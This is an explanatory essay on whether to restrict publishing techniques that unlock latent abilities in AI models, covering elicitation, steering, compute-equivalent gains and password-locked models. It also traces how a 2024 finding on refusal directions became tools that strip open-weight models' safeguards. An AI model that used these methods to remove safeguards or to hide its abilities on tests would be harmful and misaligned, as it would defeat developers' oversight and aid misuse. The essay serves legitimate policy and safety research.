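# Governing the release of techniques that unlock latent abilities in AI models

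## What elicitation and steering techniques do, and why their release is a question

An AI language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the parts after it. Developers start with random weights, run the model over an enormous body of text, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch of predictions to improve the next. This main training run, called pre-training, needs large clusters of specialised chips and is very expensive for the strongest models. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller, selected set of data. Fine-tuning turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests.

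The developer then has to decide how other people can use the model. A company that keeps a model closed runs it on its own servers and lets customers send requests, so it can watch the traffic, change the model or switch it off. A company that releases an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then download, run, alter and share them, and nobody can recall them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

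Most proposals for overseeing AI cover how developers train, test and release models. But what a model can do is not fixed at release, because researchers keep publishing techniques that get more out of existing models. Some of these techniques bring out a latent capability, an ability that the weights support but that ordinary use does not show. Whether oversight should cover the publication of these techniques is a separate question from whether it should cover the release of models, and answering it requires a careful look at what the techniques do.

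### Willing, able and taught

People use "unlocking" a model for three different things.

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen program because the verb triggers its safety training. Someone then alters the model, and it explains. Its weights could already produce the answer, and the alteration only changed how often it complies. This technique, called refusal removal, changes the model's willingness to answer, where "willingness" refers only to a pattern of behaviour. Open-weight models are especially exposed to it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that the safety behaviour that fine-tuning installs is shallow, and that people who have the weights can reverse it with few resources.

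Elicitation gets a model to show the most it can already do. A model that gets a long word problem wrong may get it right when the user asks it to work step by step, even without further training in arithmetic. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) trained a model to respond to an invented word, "~kidmode". When a request includes that word, the model explains a technical field as if to a child. The training adjusted only 4,096 numbers. That is probably too few to store the skill of explaining things to children, so they more likely activate something the model learned in pre-training.

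Teaching is different again. If somebody invents a board game this year, an older model was not trained on its rules, and clever prompting will not make it a strong player, though further training on thousands of recorded games might.

The difference between surfacing a latent ability and teaching a new one matters for policy because the obstacles differ. Removing refusals from a model that has no useful knowledge of a subject makes it more compliant but does not give it that knowledge. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with few resources may be able to surface a latent ability with very little data and computing power, whereas teaching a new one faces a higher and more predictable barrier. They also point out that, before any fine-tuning, a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can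 get identical scores on a test.

Their proposal for telling the two apart is to measure how much the training data had to put into the model. For each training example, record the model's prediction error just before it learns from that example, and call it ℓᵢ. Call the finished model's average error on fresh examples L. The excess description length is the sum of the differences:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

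A large jump in performance with a small total of information suggests that the ability was mostly there already. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and finds that elicitation needs far less information than teaching for comparable performance. The measure is useful, but it can be calculated only after someone has run the training, which limits its use for predicting what a release might enable.

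The name of the training method does not settle the matter either. A common view holds that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) merely imitates, while reinforcement learning (training on rewards) discovers. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, reject this. Example answers can carry knowledge that the model never had, if they come from a stronger model or from a search. Reward training, for its part, often holds the model close to where it started, and then it mostly shifts probability among answers that the model could already give. For two possible answers a and b, with probabilities p before training and q after it, the relation in that setting is

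log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p(a)/p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

where R is the reward and β sets how strongly training penalises drift from the original model. Say a model produces a correct solution once in 1,000 tries and a particular wrong one the other 999 times. The first term on the right is then about −6.9, and the correct solution becomes the likelier one as soon as its reward advantage exceeds 6.9β. From outside this looks like a sudden new skill, although the solution was there at the start, one time in a thousand.

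Li and Liu therefore base the distinction on what a model can produce in practice, given finite attempts and computing power. They call training elicitation if it makes reachable behaviour more reliable, and creation if it extends what is reachable. They admit that this is a diagnostic idea with no unique way to measure it. It also seems relative, since an answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts is latent for someone who can make that many attempts and recognise the right answer, but more or less absent for someone who can't. Behaviour that takes a chain of individually unlikely steps to reach is a borderline case, and a legal rule that depended on "elicited" versus "taught" would quickly run into such cases.

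### The main families of technique

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys "post-training enhancements", techniques that improve a model after its initial training.

Prompting, the lightest of these techniques, changes only the model's input text. The user adds a few solved examples or asks the model to reason step by step. Scaffolding wraps an ordinary computer program around the model. The program might split a job into parts, assign them to several copies of the model, store the copies' notes and feed their mistakes back to them. Developers use scaffolding to turn a chatbot into an agent that carries out long tasks. They can also give the model tools, such as a calculator, a calendar or a search engine, often with a little fine-tuning so that it learns when to use them.

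Another family of techniques has the model generate several answers to each question, then selects one. The system can choose the most common answer, so if a model attempts the same sum 70 times and answers "5" 50 times and "4" 20 times, the system submits "5". Alternatively, a second model trained as a checker can score the answers and pick one. Fine-tuning also improves with better data: carefully cleaned scientific papers, detailed explanations written by a larger model, or programming puzzles that a model writes and solves while a computer checks the solutions.

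These families overlap, and researchers routinely combine them. Some have also been built into the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains to techniques that let systems use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer, an approach that recognisably grew out of "think step by step".

Elicitation and steering techniques differ in the access they require. Anyone who can type to a closed model can try new prompts on it and usually build scaffolding around it. Users can fine-tune a closed model only if the company offers that option. Steering requires access to the model's internals while it runs, which in practice means having the weights or working for someone who does.

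### Steering

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every word fragment into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Steering changes that list on the fly:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model would normally produce, v is a direction (a list of numbers, as long as h, that stands for some trait), and α is a number that sets the strength. In a toy model with two-number activations, h = (2, 1), v = (0.5, −1) and α = 2 give h' = (3, −1). Real activations have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

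The direction v comes from comparing examples. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing traits, including formal tone. They had a model answer everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, once under instructions to show the trait and once under instructions to avoid it. To get v, they averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding v for formal tone at one layer later makes the model's prose more formal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that setting α to zero changes nothing and that a negative α suppresses the trait. None of this changes the weights, so removing the vector restores the original model.

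Readers do notice the effect of steering. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had 190 people rate text steered towards six emotions, collecting more than 7,000 ratings. They varied the steering strength from 0 to 0.35, and a strength of about 0.15 made the emotion stronger while the text stayed easy to follow. Steering worked best for disgust and fear and hardly at all for surprise.

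Steering is imprecise, though. Subbiah and colleagues found that too high an α makes the text incoherent, and that steering worked well for formal tone but poorly for rhyme and screenplay format. Many vectors had less effect on emails and summaries than on the short questions used to produce them, and combining several vectors weakened the traits further. The boundary between steering and fine-tuning is also blurry. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on image-generating models, notes that the smallest form of one popular fine-tuning method amounts to a steering vector whose strength varies with the input. A rule that covered only one of the two techniques would therefore be easy to evade.

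### Capability keys

In the Cambridge master's dissertation *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, Edward Kembery (2024) observes that much AI regulation relies on computing power. Training a frontier model takes a huge and visible quantity of chips, so regulators can find the few companies doing it and impose duties on them. This approach misses techniques that add ability without much more computing power. Kembery calls these techniques "capability keys", a term borrowed from video games, because they are information that people might share online and use on existing models at will.

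At one point Kembery distinguishes keys from jailbreaks, which get around safeguards. This is close to the distinction between what a model is able to do and what it is willing to do. But the category of keys is very wide. It includes fine-tuning datasets, arrangements of prompts for agents, methods for shrinking models, and the weights of dangerously capable models. Including weights blurs the comparison that makes the idea interesting, because existing proposals already address their release. It is more useful to define a key narrowly, as a method or dataset that acts on a model somebody else has built.

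Kembery's dissertation proposes that, to govern these techniques, AI companies write explicit policies on which findings are hazardous and how staff may share them. Kembery finds the one existing example, from the company Conjecture in 2022, too vague about which technologies belong at which level of secrecy. Sites that host models and research discussions would also identify dangerous material and remove it. Kembery takes seriously the objection that people have a right to share in scientific progress, but answers that companies already keep plenty of science secret without anyone calling it a violation. Kembery also doubts that hazardous information would stay contained for long.

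A year later, a much larger group touched on the same worry. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), the first edition of the research agenda, came out of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It encourages companies and countries to warn one another when they discover that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. It adds that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, rather than just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". This is one hedged sentence in a long document, and it doesn't specify who should decide. Its inclusion still matters somewhat, because such a broad group agreed to it while writing about research priorities and expressly leaving policy aside.

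The same passage also calls for research into more reliable ways to elicit harmful capabilities. Finding out how dangerous a model could become requires trying to bring those capabilities out. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, observe that people have repeatedly elicited latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release, so testing a model only with plain questions will underestimate what it can do. To compare elicitation methods, they trained models to hide an ability unless given a password, then tried to recover it without the password. According to the researchers' summary, fine-tuning worked best, prompting with a few solved examples did reasonably well, and steering was not effective. Abilities that are latent for ordinary reasons may behave differently from those hidden artificially behind a password, but the result is still a reason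 to doubt that steering is the most worrying technique.

Professional evaluators do much the same. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists two common approaches: prompting a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse, and fine-tuning a model on the dangerous task. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available, treating the result as a lower bound, and leaving a safety buffer for later discoveries. Evaluators can only test with techniques they know about. The 2026 edition of the Singapore agenda calls for evaluation reports to document the elicitation procedure, because a score means little without it. Evaluators can document a procedure without publishing it, but the aim of documenting techniques clearly conflicts with the aim of restricting their release.

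### Two objects of oversight

Oversight could apply to the model or to the technique, but techniques are harder to detect. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost around $50 million, and they report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Few organisations can build a frontier model, and those that do can be identified by the chips and electricity they use. But a graduate student can devise a prompting method, which monitoring of large training runs would not detect.

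Weights and techniques differ less in reversibility. A company can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall open weights, and Kembery argues that a technique cannot be recalled either once somebody has posted it. Techniques also have two properties that weights lack. A technique may fit on a page, so another group could discover it independently, whereas nobody will arrive at the same billions of numbers. It can also work on older models, so a method published next year may unlock abilities in models that people downloaded three years ago. Kembery therefore prefers the image of a high-water mark to that of a frontier, because every model below the line could still be affected.

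This last property also means that a reviewer deciding whether to publish a technique can first try it on the open-weight models already in circulation and see which abilities it unlocks. When the decision is whether to release a model, the reviewer has to guess at techniques that do not exist yet.

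## How much ability the techniques unlock, and at what cost

A reviewer can test existing models with and without a new technique, but the difference in scores is hard to interpret. Ten extra points on a maths test may reflect a bigger or smaller improvement than ten on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert improvements into a common unit, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain.

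### Calculating the gain

To measure a technique's gain, researchers can test a model that took compute C to train, first without the technique and then with it. They then estimate C', the compute it would take to train a model that reaches the second score without the technique. The gain is C'/C.

Suppose a model's original training took C = 10²⁵ operations, and a fine-tuning method raises its score on a test from 50% to 60%. If similar models normally need 5 × 10²⁵ operations of training to reach 60%, the gain is 5. If the fine-tuning uses 1% as much compute as the original training, or 10²³ operations, the total is 1.01 × 10²⁵. The fine-tuned model then does as well on this test as one trained with almost five times as much compute.

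A law that imposed duties on every model above 3 × 10²⁵ operations would miss the fine-tuned model, which is at about a third of that threshold but is about as capable as a model the law would cover. Lawmakers could allow for the technique by dividing the threshold by five, to 6 × 10²⁴, but the law would then also cover many models that nobody has enhanced. For a later technique with a gain of 20, the same adjustment would lower the threshold to 1.5 × 10²⁴. An organisation other than the original developer might also do the fine-tuning, using only 10²³ operations, far too few to reach the European Union's separate compute threshold for modified models.

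A gain also holds only at the scale where somebody measured it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore treats gain as a function of compute, so one technique might have a gain of 3 on a small model and 30 on a large one. The measure makes little sense for refusal removal. A model that declines every test question scores zero, and more pre-training would not make it comply, so there is no C' to estimate.

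### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers on 14 techniques for cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger one without it. They ran no experiments of their own. In one paper, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model, fine-tuned as a checker, picked the best. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute at least 26-fold.

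The table gives eight of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
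| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Having a checker choose among 100 solutions | Over 26 on one maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Agent scaffold that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times |
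| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths tests | About 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most techniques in the review had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Several techniques make each answer much more expensive, which matters to a company with millions of customers but much less to someone who wants one dangerous answer, because even 200 times the usual cost of a single answer is small.

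These figures leave out human labour, which can cost more than the compute. Training one checker to judge each step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, took about 0.001% of the compute of pre-training, but people first had to label 800,000 steps. At five seconds a label, that is more than 1,100 hours of work. In a hazardous field the labellers would also need to be experts, and a group with plenty of chips might not have any.

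The individual numbers should be treated with caution, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers tend to report the tests on which their technique does best. A very large gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that test. Combining cleaned papers with majority voting produced an estimated gain of 1,200,000 on one maths benchmark, a figure that reflects the formula more than the technique. The gain for step-by-step prompting was inflated because the larger model in the comparison had too little training for its size, and a recalculation with newer models gave smaller gains. Many gains were also limited to certain tasks. The model with the calculator and search engine also had a translation tool, but it got no better at translation.

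The review is therefore decent evidence that, on the tasks they suit, techniques that take little compute can improve performance as much as a severalfold increase in training compute. It is much weaker evidence of how much any one technique improves a model's abilities overall.

### Newer measurements

The biggest addition since then is reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model work through a problem at length before it answers. Almost a year after OpenAI released o1, its first such model, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. The paper fits a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores within a family of models, then uses it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match its reasoning counterpart. On a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o, o1's likely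 predecessor, would have needed about 9 times as much pre-training compute to match o1. Across several tests and models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10, while reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

Part of that gain comes from longer answers. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the extra thinking, which made the model produce 10 to 20 times as much text. The estimates rest on few models and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. But reasoning training helps on a much wider range of tasks than most of the techniques in the 2023 review. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, though benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, where this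 kind of training works best.

There is little evidence on the yearly rate of improvement beyond an informal estimate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an estimate from Anthropic that post-training enhancements multiply efficiency by about 3 each year, which would compound to a factor of 27 over three years. It would be wrong to apply the full factor to a three-year-old open-weight model, because larger models often benefit more from enhancements and some techniques may not work on older models at all. Still, anyone who sets a safety buffer has to assume some figure, and a factor of 27 would require a large buffer.

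Scaffolding, by contrast, may have become less important for the newest models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares its own fairly simple scaffolds with the specialised ones that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, the specialised scaffolds did no better. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* similarly found that, for two models tested with several coding scaffolds, the share of tasks solved differed by at most 8 percentage points, although the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Both studies compare one competent scaffold with another, so they do not show that a model would do as well without one.

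*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a light scaffold on eight pre-trained models that had received no further training. The scaffold consisted of a simple prompt and a more forgiving way of reading the models' commands. On a test of using software tools over several turns, it raised the share of tasks that the models solved at least once in 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. The same scaffold made finished models worse. Developers seem to have trained into their finished models much of what a scaffold used to supply, so a new general-purpose scaffold probably adds more to a raw open-weight model than to a finished assistant.

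Fine-tuning seems to require even fewer resources than it seemed to in 2023, at least when the model already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning is meant to close. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits of information from a single example are in many cases enough to unlock a large part of a model's maximum performance.

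### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability a technique has failed to unlock. Password-locked models avoid this problem. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. One 7-billion-parameter programming model wrote poor code in the style of a 1-billion-parameter model unless it got the password. The researchers could measure the model's performance with the password, so they knew how much ability there was to recover without it.

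On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Fine-tuning on one group of problems also unlocked performance on the others, and sometimes unlocked abilities that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

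The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a mediocre model, the locked model outperformed that model but fell short of its own full ability, however many answers they added. They also tried reinforcement learning for cases where people can recognise a good answer but can't write one. This often recovered most of the ability if the model started from demonstrations that were not too poor. Elicitation may therefore be least reliable for abilities that exceed those of the people doing it, which are the abilities evaluators would most like to know about.

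The Elicitation Game (Hofstätter and colleagues) compared elicitation methods on two kinds of locked model, one of them new and harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds, but steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it in the harder kind. The difference between methods matters for policy because far more people can prompt a closed model than can fine-tune it.

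These results may apply only partly to abilities that nobody hid on purpose. Locked models show that a model can fail a test while having the ability, and that a given elicitation method can miss it. An evaluator whose method fails on locked models has good reason to distrust it elsewhere. The speed of recovery is less certain to generalize, because the researchers usually installed the lock by fine-tuning a finished model, and a little more fine-tuning may simply undo it. Greenblatt and colleagues partly addressed this concern by locking some models during their initial training, with broadly similar results, but only on a toy task. The failure of steering may not generalize either, because an ordinary latent ability might correspond to a direction in the model's activations even if a password lock does not.

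Another difference is that a locked model performs well nearly every time it gets the password, whereas an ordinary model may solve a hard problem once in several hundred attempts. A dispute about reinforcement learning centres on whether such rare success counts as having the ability.

### Whether reinforcement learning brings out ability or adds it

In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The standard measure of what this adds is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model (the model before this training) solves as many problems given enough attempts, the training made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve.

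Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each got one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. In one comparison of 32-billion-parameter models, the base model was about 9 percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. Training seems to have made the model favor approaches that usually work and lose some that work only occasionally.

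One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved on a school-maths test, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) challenges their work. It proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and argues that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning.

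Oh and colleagues ran the test on agent tasks, where luck is less of a problem because the environment also checks intermediate steps. They compared 14 base models with their finished versions on three benchmarks. In 36 of the 42 combinations, the finished model gained less from repeated attempts than the base model did. On a simulated shopping task, one 31-billion-parameter base model solved over 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, against 56% for the finished version. However, the finished version solved 26% of the tasks every time, which the base model never did. The researchers switched off the finished models' extended reasoning in the main comparison, which may have held those models back.

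*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on 29 school-maths problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement came from better formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning. Steering the base model by injecting the internal features associated with arithmetic reasoning recovered only a small part of the gain from training.

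The best evidence on the other side comes from an artificial setting where the researchers knew all of the model's training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on a made-up grammar with rules such as "replace ae with c" and "replace bc with a". The model had to reduce long strings to a single symbol within a fixed output length, which was too short to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved problems of this kind within 16 attempts.

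The researchers could see how this happened by checking every step against the grammar. The model first got better at applying single rules, then began to merge them. For instance, it turned "bae" straight into "a", a step that did not appear in its pre-training data. Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the central result with an ordinary 4-billion-parameter language model on the task of simplifying logic circuits.

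Reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve long problems just by making each step more reliable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with a problem of five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, it solves the problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). To test the idea, they trained models only on single steps in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on problems of two to five steps. Success rates on these problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps.

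Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, since a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time will probably fail 128 times in a row. But it has about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, so by the standard that Yue and colleagues use, the model already had the ability. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts are reasonable, which no experiment can settle.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers what seems the most sensible reconciliation, that the answer depends on the base model. If the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning makes them frequent. If it can do every step but never combines them, training may teach it the combination, as in the made-up grammar. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs new data first. In Qu's tests on three small models, models that performed each step reliably still failed to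 improve when no complete solution came up during training, because there was nothing to reward. Given a modest number of worked combinations, they began to improve.

Present evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities today's open models already have, and sometimes combines their existing skills into new procedures. The clearest examples of new procedures come from small models and artificial tasks, so it is uncertain how common they are in large models. Yue and colleagues found that training a model on a stronger model's written-out solutions was a more dependable way to add ability. The trained model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed.

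### General methods and narrow materials

Some of these techniques are too general to restrict. Step-by-step prompting, solved examples, majority voting, ordinary agent scaffolds, and the basic methods of steering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all help with a very wide range of harmless work, and most are already in everyday use. Withholding a new variant would often achieve little, since Yue and colleagues found only slight differences between six popular reinforcement learning algorithms. A person with a reliable automatic checker could also skip the training and let the base model try a few hundred times.

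Restriction makes more sense for materials that apply a general method to a hazardous subject, such as expert demonstrations, a stronger model's worked solutions, a trained checker, or a scaffold that connects a model to specialised laboratory equipment. These materials have fewer legitimate users than a prompting method, and researchers can usually publish the general method without them. Davidson and colleagues mention that developers could train checkers on instructions for biological experiments, and they describe an agent that already used robotic hardware to synthesise chemicals. Checkers deserve particular attention because repeated attempts and reinforcement learning both depend on recognising success.

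Even here, the experiments with locked models suggest that if an ability is already latent and one good demonstration brings it out, withholding a dataset of 500 demonstrations does little to stop anyone who can write that demonstration. Withholding does more when the dataset would teach the model something it lacks. A reviewer can get some idea of which case applies by fine-tuning current open-weight models on a handful of the examples and measuring how much of the full effect appears.

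The hardest case is a general technique with a large effect, and reasoning training is the closest example. Epoch AI estimated its gain at about 10, but only on science and maths tests, and the gain is probably smaller in subjects where answers are harder to check. But if the same training also improves a model's work on a hazardous subject, the technique has no separate dangerous part to withhold. The practical safeguards then have to be applied to the models, through worst-case fine-tuning tests before release and a safety buffer large enough to cover the next such gain.

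## How techniques spread through the open-weight ecosystem

Safeguards on an open-weight model last only as long as the people running it leave them in place. Removing them used to take an expert, but for many models it no longer does. Most people who do it today probably couldn't have worked out how on their own. They depend on researchers who published a finding, programmers who turned it into code and later into an automatic tool, a website that stores altered models, and companies that rent out computers big enough to run them. One finding about refusals went through most of these steps in under two years.

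### From a paper to a paid service

In June 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and several colleagues published a paper in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. They found that a small part of a model's machinery could determine whether it refused a request, and that models became much more willing to answer without it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). The discovery required people who could analyse a network's internals and design experiments on them. They could have kept it to themselves, or an employer or funder could have asked them to. The conference that later published the paper had little say in whether the finding became public, because anyone could already read it online.

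Turning the finding into working code still took expertise. In NPR's May 2026 report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the head of an AI security company says that stripping a model used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab. Even so, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, hosted about 600 models altered by this method in 2024, so going from one paper to hundreds of altered models took at most a little over six months.

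An automatic tool then removed most of the need for skill. NPR reports that it can finish in a few minutes, and the executive says anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do the data scientist's job. The tool has gained users since February 2026, about 20 months after the paper. The site hosting the code could take it down, but the developer is already preparing to keep the tool available if platforms act against stripped models.

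With such tools available, new models lose their safeguards quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Baptista and Chen describe the protections as systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, plus training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work while Z.ai runs the model, but someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The effects of the training remain in the downloaded weights, but people can remove them. Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) reports that altered copies were online within days of the release.

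A model of that size is too large for a $400 laptop. Vonk reports that Anthropic's researchers spent about $4,400 on computing to strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 themselves, and that they estimate it would cost $1,200 for a team that has done it before. The developer can intervene only before releasing the weights, by delaying the release or making the safeguards harder to remove.

After one person has done that work and uploaded the result, nobody else has to, and downloading it takes no skill. Running it is harder, because GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. Most people would have to rent that hardware or pay an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and charges for use. The market for ordinary open models is already large. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models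 on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. The organisation Tech Against Terrorism warns that somebody in a permissive country could sell access to a stripped frontier model in the same way, but it gives no example of this happening.

Intervention looks most practical at the start and end of this route. Only a few people can hold back a finding, though they have to decide before anyone knows what others will do with it. Hosting platforms and inference providers are also fairly few, and they can test the finished model's behaviour. In between, many programmers can write the code and many people can run it.

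### Whether withholding the paper would have mattered

Keeping the 2024 paper's finding secret would not have kept safeguards in place, because fine-tuning could already remove them. In October 2023, eight months before the paper, Simon Lermen and colleagues reported that less than $200 of fine-tuning had cut a 70-billion-parameter open model's refusal rate to roughly 1%. The same month, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that a few dollars of fine-tuning could remove the safety behaviour of a closed commercial model.

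The finding mainly made altering models more convenient. Unlike fine-tuning, the newer method doesn't need suitable training examples, so it was probably easier to automate. Models altered by the newer method now outnumber those altered in other ways on Hugging Face, according to research by a counterterrorism consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, cited by NPR. Without the newer method, some of the people who uploaded those models would presumably have used fine-tuning, but nobody knows how many.

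Secrecy might not have lasted long, because many groups were studying the internals of the same open models in 2024 and another would probably have made the same discovery. Publication also helped developers by showing that refusals could depend on a small, removable part of the model.

Withholding the paper might have delayed the spread by some months and left fewer stripped models today. Withholding the automatic tool would arguably have made more difference, because the tool let people strip models even if they could not have used the paper. But with the paper public, any competent programmer could have written another tool.

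The case also shows a weakness in testing a technique on existing models before publishing it. A reviewer who did this in June 2024 would have seen open models become more compliant, but those models had little ability to carry out a serious cyberattack. Even GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released two years later, scored zero on one of Anthropic's tests of whether a model can build cyberattacks. GLM-5.3, released within about two months of GLM-5.2, scored above zero. The technique became more dangerous as open models improved, though nobody had changed it, and a reviewer in 2024 would have had to forecast two years of that improvement to anticipate the danger.

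### How many stripped models there are, and how they respond

By May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by the 2024 method, according to NPR, about ten times as many as in 2024. Stokel-Walker's figure of more than 6,500 for July isn't directly comparable, because it covers three tags that people use for models without safeguards, while NPR's covers only the one method. Neither figure measures how many people use the models. One original model can also account for many entries, since different people upload their own altered versions. The growth is good evidence that removing a model's safeguards has become easy and popular, but weak evidence of how much misuse has grown.

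In a pilot published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorism and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two of the 27 were stripped models that third parties had made and uploaded. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%.

The models with their safeguards intact did not do especially well. Across the pilot, 57% of responses were full refusals, and in another 15% the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. Models complied 17% of the time when the stated reason for a request was an explicit wish to cause harm, and 42% of the time when that reason was changed to research. One of the two safest models was open-weight, so openness alone did not make a model more compliant.

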